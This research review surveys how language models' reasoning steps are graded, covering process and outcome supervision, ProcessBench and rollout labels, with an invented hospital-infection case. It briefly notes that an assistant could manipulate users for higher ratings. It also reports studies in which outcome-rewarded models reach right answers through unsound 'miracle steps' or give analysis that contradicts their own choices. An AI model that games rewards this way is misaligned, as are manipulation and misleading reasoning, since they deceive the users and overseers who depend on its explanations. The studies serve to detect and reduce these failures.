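# What makes an intermediate reasoning step correct when the outcome cannot be verified

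## What is a reasoning step, and when can an outcome not be verified?

Large language models usually write out some reasoning before answering a hard question. Developers often grade that reasoning as well as the answer, either to train the model or to choose among several of its solutions. To do this, they need a way to decide whether a step is correct. In mathematics, they can use the answer key and count a step as good if solutions that continue from it tend to reach the known answer. Much of the work people want from language models, such as explaining why a number changed or drafting a recommendation, has no answer key, so it is unclear what makes a step correct.

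### An example and the basic terms

Later sections return to the following invented case. A hospital asks an analyst why infections on one of its wards doubled in March. She reasons as follows.

1. She confirms the rise: recorded infections did double.
2. She suspects a new catheter supplier.
3. She finds that a ward which kept the old supplier saw a rise too, and drops the idea.
4. She notices that swab testing changed in March.
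5. She argues that doubled testing could double the number of detected cases.
6. She concludes that the rise is mostly better detection.

No answer key exists for this question. The hospital asked because it did not know.

If a language model had written these six lines, they would form a *trace*, the whole sequence from question to answer. A *step* is a segment of the trace that receives its own grade. Step boundaries are a matter of convention. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), reports that many methods split traces at sentences or blank lines, and that step size varies with the format of the model's training texts. A *prefix* is the question together with all steps up to some point. The *policy* is the model that writes the next step from a given prefix.

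A policy picks its words partly at random, so it can continue the same prefix in many ways. A *rollout* is one complete continuation, sampled to see where the prefix leads. Of ten rollouts from the end of step 3, six might give the swabs as the cause, three a staffing change and one the weather. Grading step 3 by its rollouts requires deciding which of them ended well. An *answer checker* is a procedure that decides this reliably, for instance by matching a number to the known solution or by running a program against its tests. A *judge* is a language model asked to give the grade instead, and it can be wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) describes judges' scores as proxies for the intended objective. A hospital that wanted automatic grades for the ward question would have only a judge.

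### From grading answers to grading steps

*Outcome supervision* gives feedback on the final answer alone, and *process supervision* gives feedback on every step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes these types of feedback from the scoring models that developers train. An *outcome reward model* predicts whether a complete response ends in the right answer, while a *process reward model* predicts whether a single step is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) formally defines the process reward model as taking both the prefix and the step as input, so the same sentence can score well after one prefix and badly after another.

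*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. It measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with a right final answer contained at least one wrong step. One policy learned by imitating complete human solutions, and another learned only from which of its own solutions reached the right answer. They did about equally well on final answers, with error rates of 22.3% and 23.5%. Their step error rates differed more, at 11.4% and 19.8%, but these figures are uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. Depending on whether an error counts only when both raters marked it or when either did, the rate ranges from roughly 5 to 18% for the first policy and 8 to 32% for the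 second.

For example, the policy trained on answers alone was asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, 12.

To train a process reward model, Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution, defined as a step that stated something incorrect or that a solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. They obtained usable labels for 1,560 solutions. Their outcome reward model was trained only on labels based on the final answer, yet its predictions matched those labels on only 77% of steps and the annotators' labels on 85%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They also warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics,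 where a wrong step usually reduces the chance of a right answer. In other domains bad conduct can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may earn higher satisfaction ratings. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases a training method on the same effect, with a similar condition that the validity of the steps determines the outcome.

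As a general rule, Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Open-ended work would therefore get process feedback, but nobody has an easy way to tell which steps in such work deserve a good grade.

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI took up the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using a more capable model, GPT-4, and much harder problems from a collection called MATH. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers were told to mark a step neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also moved towards the solution, and negative otherwise. The labels therefore combine freedom from error with usefulness, although a step can have one without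 the other. For nearly all of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step.

The resulting process reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each of its steps was correct. Lightman and colleagues used it to select the best of many sampled solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and the selected solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model and a simple majority vote among the samples both did worse. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, which makes them harder to compare. In a smaller experiment on identical data, with the large process reward model providing the labels instead of humans, step feedback again did better than outcome feedback.

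This success relied heavily on an answer key. The labellers saw the correct final answer to each problem, and Lightman and colleagues had already identified most of the solutions they sent to the labellers as having wrong final answers. The researchers also used final answers to decide which reward model performed best. They did not expect easy-to-check answers to remain available in more complex domains.

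Human labels are also expensive, so later teams often replaced them with rollouts. Rollouts cost less, but *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) observes that teams using them usually infer a step's quality from final outcomes. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the correctness of a single action by an agent, a system that acts through software tools, is not clear-cut, and developers also estimate it from what eventually happens.

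Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is a prominent form of outcome supervision. A program, such as an answer matcher or a test suite, scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The method suits mathematics and code, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, stresses that it applies only when someone can verify the outputs objectively.

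### How ProcessBench tests a step grader

Many researchers test step graders on *ProcessBench*, a benchmark built at Alibaba (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Each test case is a mathematics problem with a written solution, and the grader must identify the earliest step that contains an error or report that there is none. Errors include miscalculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications. Only the earliest error counts, because it is debatable whether later steps are correct once they build on a wrong value.

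The 3,400 cases come from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, four public problem sets of rising difficulty. Twelve open models wrote the solutions. Some models broke their text into many fragments and others into a few long paragraphs, so Zheng and colleagues had one of the twelve, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, redo the paragraph breaks in every solution so that each paragraph would contain one complete step. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution. Up to five annotators checked each one, and the team discarded the solutions for which no three agreed on the error's location, about 30% of the total.

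The headline score is called F1. Let *a* be the grader's accuracy on faulty traces, where it must point to the right step, and *b* its accuracy on sound traces, where it must raise no alarm. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A grader that is right on 90% of sound traces and 30% of faulty ones gets 45, whereas an ordinary average would give 60. A grader that approves everything gets zero. A process reward model outputs a score for each step, so evaluating it this way requires a cut-off. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error, and treats the trace as sound if no step does.

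When the benchmark appeared, a small model trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5 across the four sets. GPT-4o scored 61.9 when simply asked to criticise the solutions, and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. These scores are nearly two years old and are useful mainly for interpreting later ones.

A second finding has held up better. Annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right final answer, compared with 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Uesato and colleagues remarked that wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. That holds for GSM8K, the only dataset they worked on, but not for Olympiad-level problems, at least with the open models of 2024.

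ProcessBench has limits that matter for open-ended reasoning. Even doctoral-level annotators hesitated when they were unsure of the correct approach, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. The discarded cases probably include many of the hardest. A high F1 is evidence that a grader can find mistakes in mathematics where well-informed experts agree. It doesn't show whether the grader could do the same for the ward analysis, because the benchmark contains nothing of that sort.

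### Three kinds of unverifiable outcome

People call an outcome unverifiable for different reasons. The AI researcher Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists properties that make a task easy to verify, including an objective truth, meaning that everyone agrees what a good solution is, and a check that takes seconds and can run on many solutions at once. A task can have an objective truth without a fast check, but if it has no objective truth, faster checking doesn't help.

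**A correct answer exists, but checking it is impractical.** In the ward question, the analyst's conclusion about whether infections rose among the patients is right or wrong even if no one ever finds out. The hospital could learn more by returning to the old testing routine for some months and seeing whether the count fell back, but no one can do that for each of a thousand sampled answers. Grading a step by its rollouts still makes sense in principle, since each rollout ends in a true or a false explanation, but we have no practical way to tell which. Any substitute for the check, such as a judge or a vote among the model's own answers, introduces errors, and these may well favour the explanation that sounds most plausible.

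**Many answers are acceptable, and they differ in quality.** *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a step grader for doctors' notes on patient visits. Some of what it penalises is plainly wrong, such as an invented referral to a neurologist. But the aim is to select the note that is most accurate and that physicians prefer, and two notes without a false statement can still differ by that standard. Bansal, Edke and Amer (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, describe the same problem at the investment firm Vanguard, where a model rewrites search queries over financial documents. Only a subject-matter expert can tell how good a rewrite is.

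Here the grader can't simply count the rollouts that reach a "correct answer", and must either set a cut-off for what is good enough or average the quality of the endings. Majority voting is difficult because two good notes rarely match word for word. A *reference answer*, which somebody has accepted as good, is only one of many good answers, so a step towards a different good note may look like a mistake when compared with it.

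**The standard itself is in dispute.** The blog post *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) excludes tasks such as judging the beauty of a poem or a painting, on the grounds that their evaluation rests largely on social norms and sentiment. The same difficulty arises well beyond art. Suppose the hospital had asked whether the doubled swab testing was worthwhile. Two administrators could accept every figure in the analysis and still disagree, because one cares more about early detection and the other about the nurses' time. A judge's grade would then depend on how that judge weighed the two, and even a panel in perfect agreement might only share the same preferences. Individual steps can still contain plain errors of fact or arithmetic, but whether a step leads towards a good answer has no settled meaning until somebody chooses a standard.

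Published work does not always separate these cases. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria that a judge uses to grade an answer. It covers tasks with a reference answer where a verdict of right or wrong misses much of the quality, tasks with no reference answer, creative writing, and open questions whose answers vary too much to match against a reference. Rubrics can plausibly help with all of these, though for different reasons. A rubric for clinical notes records what physicians already look for, whereas anyone who writes a rubric for the cost of swab testing implicitly decides a disputed question.

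The distinction also affects how widely the available evidence applies. Most experiments on grading steps without an answer checker use mathematics problems and hide the answers from the method under test. These problems resemble the ward question in that a correct answer exists but is unavailable to the method. Experimenters can use the hidden answer afterwards to measure how well the method did. For the clinical note, they would have to compare the method's output with a range of acceptable texts, and for the dispute over testing costs they would have nothing to compare it with.

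## How do valid, useful and successful steps differ?

Calling a reasoning step correct may mean that it contains no mistake, that it helps answer the question, or that solutions continuing from it tend to succeed. Steps that meet one of these criteria on easy mathematics problems usually meet the others, and many researchers have used one word for all three. On harder problems, a step can meet one criterion and fail another. The difference matters more in open-ended work, because a grader can check for some mistakes without knowing the answer but needs the answer to tell whether solutions succeed.

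### Four criteria for a step

In their survey, Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria that researchers apply to steps into four groups.

*Groundedness* means that a step agrees with the information supplied with the question. If a supplied document lists New York as the birthplace of the drummer Buddy Rich, a step stating that he was born in Chicago is ungrounded.

A step is *valid* if its reasoning contains no error. If earlier steps establish that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step "he died in 1965" is invalid, whatever the question said about him. Researchers who work on factual questions usually define validity by entailment. Some require earlier steps to imply the new one, which rules out any guess. Others require only that earlier steps do not contradict it, which allows nearly any guess. In mathematics, validity usually means plain correctness, such as an accurate calculation.

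A step is *coherent* if earlier steps have supplied everything it relies on. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step has explained the 42, even if a reader could work out where it came from. How much a writer may leave out is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier mention two research teams that annotated material from the same dataset but differed on whether the step "a part of something is present in that something" was necessary.

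*Utility* means that the step contributes to reaching the correct final answer, and researchers read this in two ways. On one reading, a step has utility if it is part of a correct solution. In the Game of 24, players must make 24 from four given numbers by simple arithmetic. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, the step 5 + 7 = 12 has utility because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24 complete a solution. On the other reading, utility is the probability of reaching the correct answer from that point on. This probability is the *prefix value*. For a prefix *h* and a given policy,

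V(*h*) = probability that the policy, continuing from *h*, reaches a correct answer.

In this report, a *valid* step follows from what precedes it and contains no error, so an ungrounded step is also invalid. A *useful* step contributes to answering the question. A *successful* step leaves the policy with a high prefix value. Unlike validity, success therefore depends on the policy as well as the step.

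### Four steps towards one sum

Suppose a policy has to add the first hundred odd numbers, from 1 to 199. The answer is 10,000, and the policy normally gets it in 90% of attempts.

It might begin by remarking that none of the numbers is even. The remark is true and does nothing. The prefix value is still 90%, so the step counts as successful although it contributed nothing. (A grader can avoid this by measuring *progress*, the change in prefix value, which here is zero.)

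The policy might instead start adding, writing 1 + 3 = 4 and then 4 + 5 = 9. Both sums are right, and continuing without error would give 10,000, so the step is valid and belongs to a correct solution. But 97 additions remain. If the policy commits to this route and makes an uncorrected error in one addition out of a hundred, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99⁹⁷, or about 38%. The step has more than halved the chance of success, though it would not have reduced it for a policy with a calculator.

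Third, the policy could write, "Any hundred numbers have an average of 100, so the total is 100 × 100." The premise is false, so the step is invalid, but it still leads to the right answer because these particular numbers do average 100.

The policy might instead generalize from the first few totals, 1, 4 and 9, and state that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². Three cases don't prove a general rule, so this step is also invalid on the strict definition. But the shortest solution starts with this idea, and the policy may go on to prove it. If the policy had written "perhaps" before the rule, a strict grader would have had little to object to, because a conjecture asserts less than a claim, but the rest of the solution might have been the same.

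### Grading the ward analysis

The analyst's six steps are harder to grade because nobody knows why infections rose. The table below considers two possible explanations, better detection and a change in staffing. Its entries for the chance of success are guesses about how a typical policy would continue.

| Step | Valid? | Useful? | Chance of success if detection is the cause | Chance of success if staffing is the cause |
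|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirms the rise | Yes | Yes, it settles what needs explaining | Little change | Little change |
| 2. Suspects the catheter supplier | As a suspicion, but not as a claim | Only if ruling out a cause counts | Falls | Falls |
| 3. Drops the supplier | Reasonable, but not a proof | Yes, it removes a false lead | Recovers | Recovers |
| 4. Notices that testing changed | Yes | Depends on the cause | Rises | Falls |
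| 5. Argues that doubled testing could double detected cases | As a possibility, but "doubled" lacks support | Depends on the cause | Rises | Falls |
| 6. Concludes that the rise is mostly better detection | No | Only if it is true | 100% | 0% |

The entries for validity are the same whichever explanation is true, so a careful reader can find the weaknesses in steps 3, 5 and 6 without knowing the cause. In step 3, the rise on the other ward is good evidence against the supplier, although the new catheters might still have made matters worse on her own ward. Step 5 assumes that testing doubled, but step 4 established only that it changed, so step 5 is incoherent in Lee and Hockenmaier's sense. Step 6 infers what is mostly the case from what could be the case. The analyst could have supported it by checking whether the share of positive swabs stayed the same.

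The two success columns differ from step 4 on, and the hospital can't tell which one applies. Even a step with nothing wrong in it, such as noticing the change in testing, may have led the analyst away from the correct answer.

### How labelling schemes mix the senses

People who label steps for training rarely distinguish these properties. The instructions for PRM800K defined a neutral step as one that is correct but does not move towards the solution. Elsewhere in the same paper, Lightman and colleagues describe neutral as a label for ambiguity, to be used for steps such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that is "technically still valid". A harmless restatement and a misleading suggestion can therefore receive the same label, although only the suggestion makes success less likely. Lightman and colleagues left open whether to count neutral labels as positive or negative when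 using the scores. That choice determines whether steps are graded for something close to validity, if neutral counts as positive, or for usefulness, if it counts as negative.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *PSPO*, collected about 34,000 human labels for steps in solutions to numerical reasoning questions. Labelers gave a step 1 if it was correct and contributed to the answer, 0 if it was correct but did not help, and −1 if it contained an error or was irrelevant. The remark that none of the odd numbers is even could reasonably get either 0 or −1, since it is correct but irrelevant. The distinction between these two labels largely disappears in the reward, which is the predicted probability of the label 1, so a step that the reward model confidently places in either lower class scores close to zero. *Omni-MATH* (2024), which introduced one of the problem sets behind ProcessBench, also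 classes steps that are merely unrelated to the answer as faulty.

Labelling schemes also disagree about how to grade a reasonable step that leads in the wrong direction. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step grading to subjects beyond mathematics, reserves its best label for steps that are accurate, easy to verify, appropriate in context and a sensible way to approach the problem, even if the direction later proves wrong. The analyst's suspicion of the supplier could qualify for that label. A true step that takes extensive effort to check gets the worst label. By contrast, Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if a solver would have to undo it. *AutoPRM* (2024) adopts that definition and marks everything after the first such mistake as incorrect. An annotator who read step 2 of the ward analysis as a commitment to the supplier would have to mark steps 3 to 6 incorrect,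 including the one in which the analyst corrects herself. *BioPRM* (2026), which deals with laboratory protocols, does not automatically treat later steps as wrong because an earlier one contains an error.

Even schemes that grade only for validity can require different amounts of justification for a step. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader on labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. These labels mark the first step that lacks justification, whereas ProcessBench counts missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. At three successive points in training, the grader flagged a step before the official first error in 158, 236 and 379 cases. The paper attributes most of the grader's weakness on ProcessBench to this difference in conventions, but has not tested that explanation. In one of its examples, a step that used a true fact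 about divisibility failed because the Lean version cited the fact in a form that the software library did not accept.

Usefulness appears to be harder to label consistently than correctness. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies models that search for documents before answering, and compares one language model's labels with those of a stronger one. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labelling models had to decide whether a step provided "new useful information". The last figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample. Labels based on success appeared more dependable in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which labels steps by how often their rollouts succeed. The researchers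 changed only 46 of 450 such labels after inspecting them by hand, but agreement was probably higher because they were correcting existing labels instead of labelling afresh.

These differences affect trained graders. In results Lee and Hockenmaier gathered from three benchmarks, models that detected contradictions between steps well usually also detected missing premises well. Skill at judging groundedness was a poor predictor of skill at judging validity. Process reward models trained on the chance of success were markedly worse at finding errors than models trained on validity labels from the same starting point. Researchers still often train a grader on one of these two properties and test it on the other.

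### Right answers from unsound steps

In the best-known measurement of the gap between right answers and valid reasoning, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 259 of 500 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers (51.8%). They also included 500 solutions with wrong answers, and 75.9% of all 1,000 contained an error. Neither figure is the error rate of any particular model, because the researchers used solutions from several models and balanced the sample so that neither the weakest nor the strongest would dominate. Annotators often disagreed about where an error was, and the first three all chose the same step for only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions.

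Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked at how such solutions reach the right answer. They took a small open model, Qwen3-4B, trained it with a reward for right answers only, and had four annotators examine its flawed solutions to competition problems. They sorted 131 flaws into six types:

- **Neglected conditions (34).** The model divides by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero, and luckily it isn't.
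- **Numerical coincidence (22).** The model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, which happens to give the correct 1/4.
- **Overgeneralisation (21).** The model tests a rule on a few cases and declares it proven.
- **Miracle steps (21).** After some confused or invalid work, the correct expression appears with no derivation.
- **Unverified assumptions (18).** The model assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the triangle with the largest area, which the question asks about, turns out to be so.
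- **Irrelevant errors (15).** The model finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value.

In one example, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tried two simple pairs, which failed, and then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it. It checked this pair only for *n* = 1 and presented it as the only solution. Guessing the pair was a legitimate way to begin, like guessing that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², but the solution is unsound because the model never proved the guess.

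Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had sometimes memorised the answer. They had it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems on which it had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of unsound solution. This is consistent with memorisation during training but, as they acknowledge, doesn't prove it. They also gave stronger models 32 problems chosen because every right answer from their small model had come from an unsound solution. They found unsound solutions with right answers in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates are not typical of current systems, because the problems were chosen to provoke such failures and newer models have replaced all four.

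To remedy this, Mang and colleagues replaced the reward for right answers with a score for the reasoning. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a rubric for each problem, listing what a sound solution must establish by whatever method, and trained a small model to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. They then sampled 1,024 solutions to each problem on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The share of problems with at least one solution that was both right and sound rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

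Gemini also judged which solutions were sound, so the same model helped set the standard and measure the improvement. Comparisons with human experts were reassuring, as Gemini's verdicts had an F1 of 0.90 and showed no bias towards solutions from the rubric-trained model. The method still relied on an answer key, because Mang and colleagues discarded training problems on which Gemini's solution disagreed with the reference answer.

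Chess allows a cleaner test because a program can check many of the individual claims in an analysis. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first taught two open models to analyse positions in a fixed format. For each candidate move, the model states details such as what the move captures, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. They compared these statements with the calculations of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. They then trained the models on positions from 50,000 puzzles, rewarding one version only for good moves and another for accurate statements as well.

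| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in winning chance | Final move matches own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for moves | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for moves and statements | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, format only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for moves | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
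| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for moves and statements | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Rewarding moves alone made both models much better at choosing moves and worse at explaining them. For the Llama-based model, the error in the stated winning chances rose by 112%. An average error of 0.732 is worse than that of a model that always states a 50% chance, which could never be off by more than 0.5. The last column gives the share of positions in which the model chose the move it had rated highest. This share fell by more than two thirds for the Llama-based model, so most of its choices contradicted its own analysis.

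Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on grade-school mathematics with a much smaller model. Rewarding only the final answers raised answer accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of solutions whose final answer matched the preceding reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. The share of correct calculations within the steps rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%, although the paper's abstract says the arithmetic got worse. When the steps were rewarded too, 90.5% of calculations were correct and answer accuracy stayed about the same.

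If a model can play a move that its analysis argues against, the analysis may have had little to do with the choice. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this directly. They cut a trace off after *k* tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and made the model answer at once. Let *p*ₖ be the probability it then gives to its original answer, and *p*_T the probability after the full trace of *T* tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is the average distance between the two:

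CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. A score near zero means the model's answer was effectively fixed before it wrote the reasoning. For the second measure, sufficiency, Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the trace and asked another language model to work it out, once with the question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. This test is lenient, because a clear argument for a wrong answer could pass it.

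Yu and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 puzzle-like tasks, rewarding only correct answers. The reasoning's causal importance fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency on 17. Where both ended up very low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, averaging 5 percentage points better. On the other tasks, training with reasoning was better by 18 points. Outcome rewards therefore don't always make the reasoning irrelevant. They improved both measures by first training on a few good traces, or by adding either measure to the reward, which left accuracy about the same. The main results come from a small model, and the larger ones they tested had at most 7 billion parameters.

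Causal importance differs from usefulness as defined above. A step can help a lot in solving the problem on paper even if the model would have given the same answer without it. Checking such a trace would show that a good argument for the answer exists, but not how the model arrived at it.

### Is success all that matters?

One could reply that people ask questions to get right answers, so a step is good to the extent that it makes a right answer more likely. On this view, the wild claim about averages was a better step than the careful addition, and flawed reasoning does no harm if the answer is right. Success is also easy to measure where an answer key exists. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that measuring utility by probability requires no human labels or model solution. The chess results also offer some support, since rewarding accurate analysis made the analysis much better but improved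 the choice of moves by less than half a percentage point.

Those results show only that good reasoning was unnecessary for the moves. A chess player who wants to learn from the analysis, or a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, also needs the reasoning to be right. There is also evidence that ignoring validity can reduce success. In their smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained one outcome reward model on labels from the answer key and another on whole-solution labels from their large process reward model. The second was noticeably better at selecting solutions with right answers. They attribute the difference to solutions that reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, which the answer key marks as good examples. Similarly, Mang and colleagues' rubric rewards produced more right answers than rewards for right answers did. These findings come from mathematics, where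 a method that works by luck on one problem tends to fail on the next.

More basically, success can serve as the standard only where someone can observe it. The analyst's fourth step has a definite prefix value, but the hospital cannot find out what it is. If a judge graded the continuations instead, the score would measure how often they satisfy the judge. The question of whether the extra testing was worthwhile doesn't even have an unknown value to estimate until somebody chooses a standard.

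Lightman and colleagues observe that, without an easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. This rule is reasonable for a mathematical proof, in which valid steps from true premises guarantee a true conclusion. It is less adequate for the ward, where the analyst must draw conclusions from incomplete evidence and could reach a false one without making a mistake. A grader who looked only for mistakes would also give full marks to six true remarks about the ward that explained nothing.

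## What do labels made by rollouts measure when the answer can be checked?

When an answer key exists, developers can use rollouts to label steps without anyone reading them for mistakes. Many teams have used these labels to train graders meant to find errors, but the labels estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer from a given step.

### How rollout labelling works

The version that later teams most often build on is Math-Shepherd, from 2023. It works as follows.

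1. Take a question with a known answer and have a model write a solution.
2. Split the solution into steps, for instance at blank lines.
3. From the end of each step, sample *K* completions.
4. Compare the final answer of each completion with the known answer.
5. Turn the number of successes, *M*, into a label.

The *soft label* is the fraction *M*/*K*. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 if none does.

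*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applied this recipe at Alibaba to about 500,000 questions, with six to eight solutions per question and eight completions per step. The researchers deleted every step after the first one labelled 0 because they considered the validity of later steps irrelevant once an error had occurred. This is a form of the *first-error convention*, which counts steps before the first error as correct and either leaves out later steps or counts them as wrong.

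Labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 completions. OmegaPRM, from *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, avoids most of them with binary search. It tests a step in the middle of a faulty solution. If some completions from that step succeed, it looks for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. A 16-step solution then takes about four tests instead of up to 16. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, noticed that first errors come earlier in harder problems, so they start the search earlier there. They also sample more completions for those problems, and report 64% lower costs than testing the steps in order. Binary search assumes that once all completions from one step fail, those from every later step fail too, which may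 not hold if the solver makes a mistake and later corrects it.

### Why the labels do not measure validity

A soft label estimates prefix value for the model that wrote the completions. Sampling more completions brings the estimate closer to that model's true chance of success, but does not show whether the step is correct.

Hard labels look more like verdicts, but they depend on the same quantity. If the prefix value is *V*, the probability that a step receives the label 1 is

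1 − (1 − *V*)ᴷ

With eight completions, an invalid step has a 99.6% chance of being labelled correct if the model recovers from it half the time. A valid step has a 43% chance of being labelled wrong if the model succeeds from it one time in ten.

In the earlier example of adding the odd numbers from 1 to 199, the false claim that any hundred numbers average 100 led directly to the right answer, so it would get a label of 1 under both schemes. The careful addition contained no error, but its soft label would be about 0.38, while its hard label would almost certainly be 1.

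*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The two agreed on 61.0 to 66.5% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the completions. Agreement was slightly lower with a general model of 32 billion parameters than with a mathematical one of 1.5 billion, and taking more samples did not eliminate the disagreement. Some disagreement is expected because the human labels mix validity with usefulness, but these agreement rates are low for a yes-or-no question.

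Graders trained on such labels can give low scores to correct steps and high scores to wrong ones. Xie and colleagues show a grader that gave 40.3 points out of 100 to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 into 23, but 88.9 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) labelled the ProcessBench solutions with four different models and found a pattern in the labels' errors. The labels placed the first error too early, marking valid steps as wrong, mostly on questions that the completing model was too weak to solve often. A capable Qwen model placed the first error too late, marking wrong steps as valid, mostly on questions that it usually solved, presumably because it had repaired the mistake.

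### Two tests that rank the labels in opposite orders

Zhang and colleagues measured how this affects a trained grader. They labelled the same 860,000 samples twice, once using rollouts and once using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge the steps. They trained one grader on each set of labels and a third on PRM800K, which has human labels. The third grader's training data had different solutions as well as different labels, so only the first two graders form a controlled comparison.

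They tested the graders on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection. In best-of-8 selection, the grader scored each step of eight solutions to a problem and chose the solution whose step scores had the highest product. The result is how often the chosen solution had the right answer, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1, average | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Best-of-8 accuracy |
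|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels worked best on grade-school problems and failed on Olympiad-level ones. On Omni-MATH, the grader trained on them found the first error in 12.1% of faulty solutions and flagged an error in 45.6% of the correct ones. The models completing the solutions probably failed on many of these problems even from valid steps, which would have trained the grader to flag steps in hard problems whether or not they were valid.

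The order is reversed in best-of-8 selection. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. Marking such a solution down improves a grader's score on ProcessBench but can lower its score in best-of-8, where only the final answer counts. A grader can predict success without marking these solutions down. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a grader trained on PRM800K located the error in 38.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.8% for one trained on the published Math-Shepherd labels.

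For graders trained on rollout labels, rating a solution by the score of its last step worked better than multiplying the scores of all its steps. Each score is already a prediction of whether the solution will reach the correct answer, so multiplying them counts the same risk several times.

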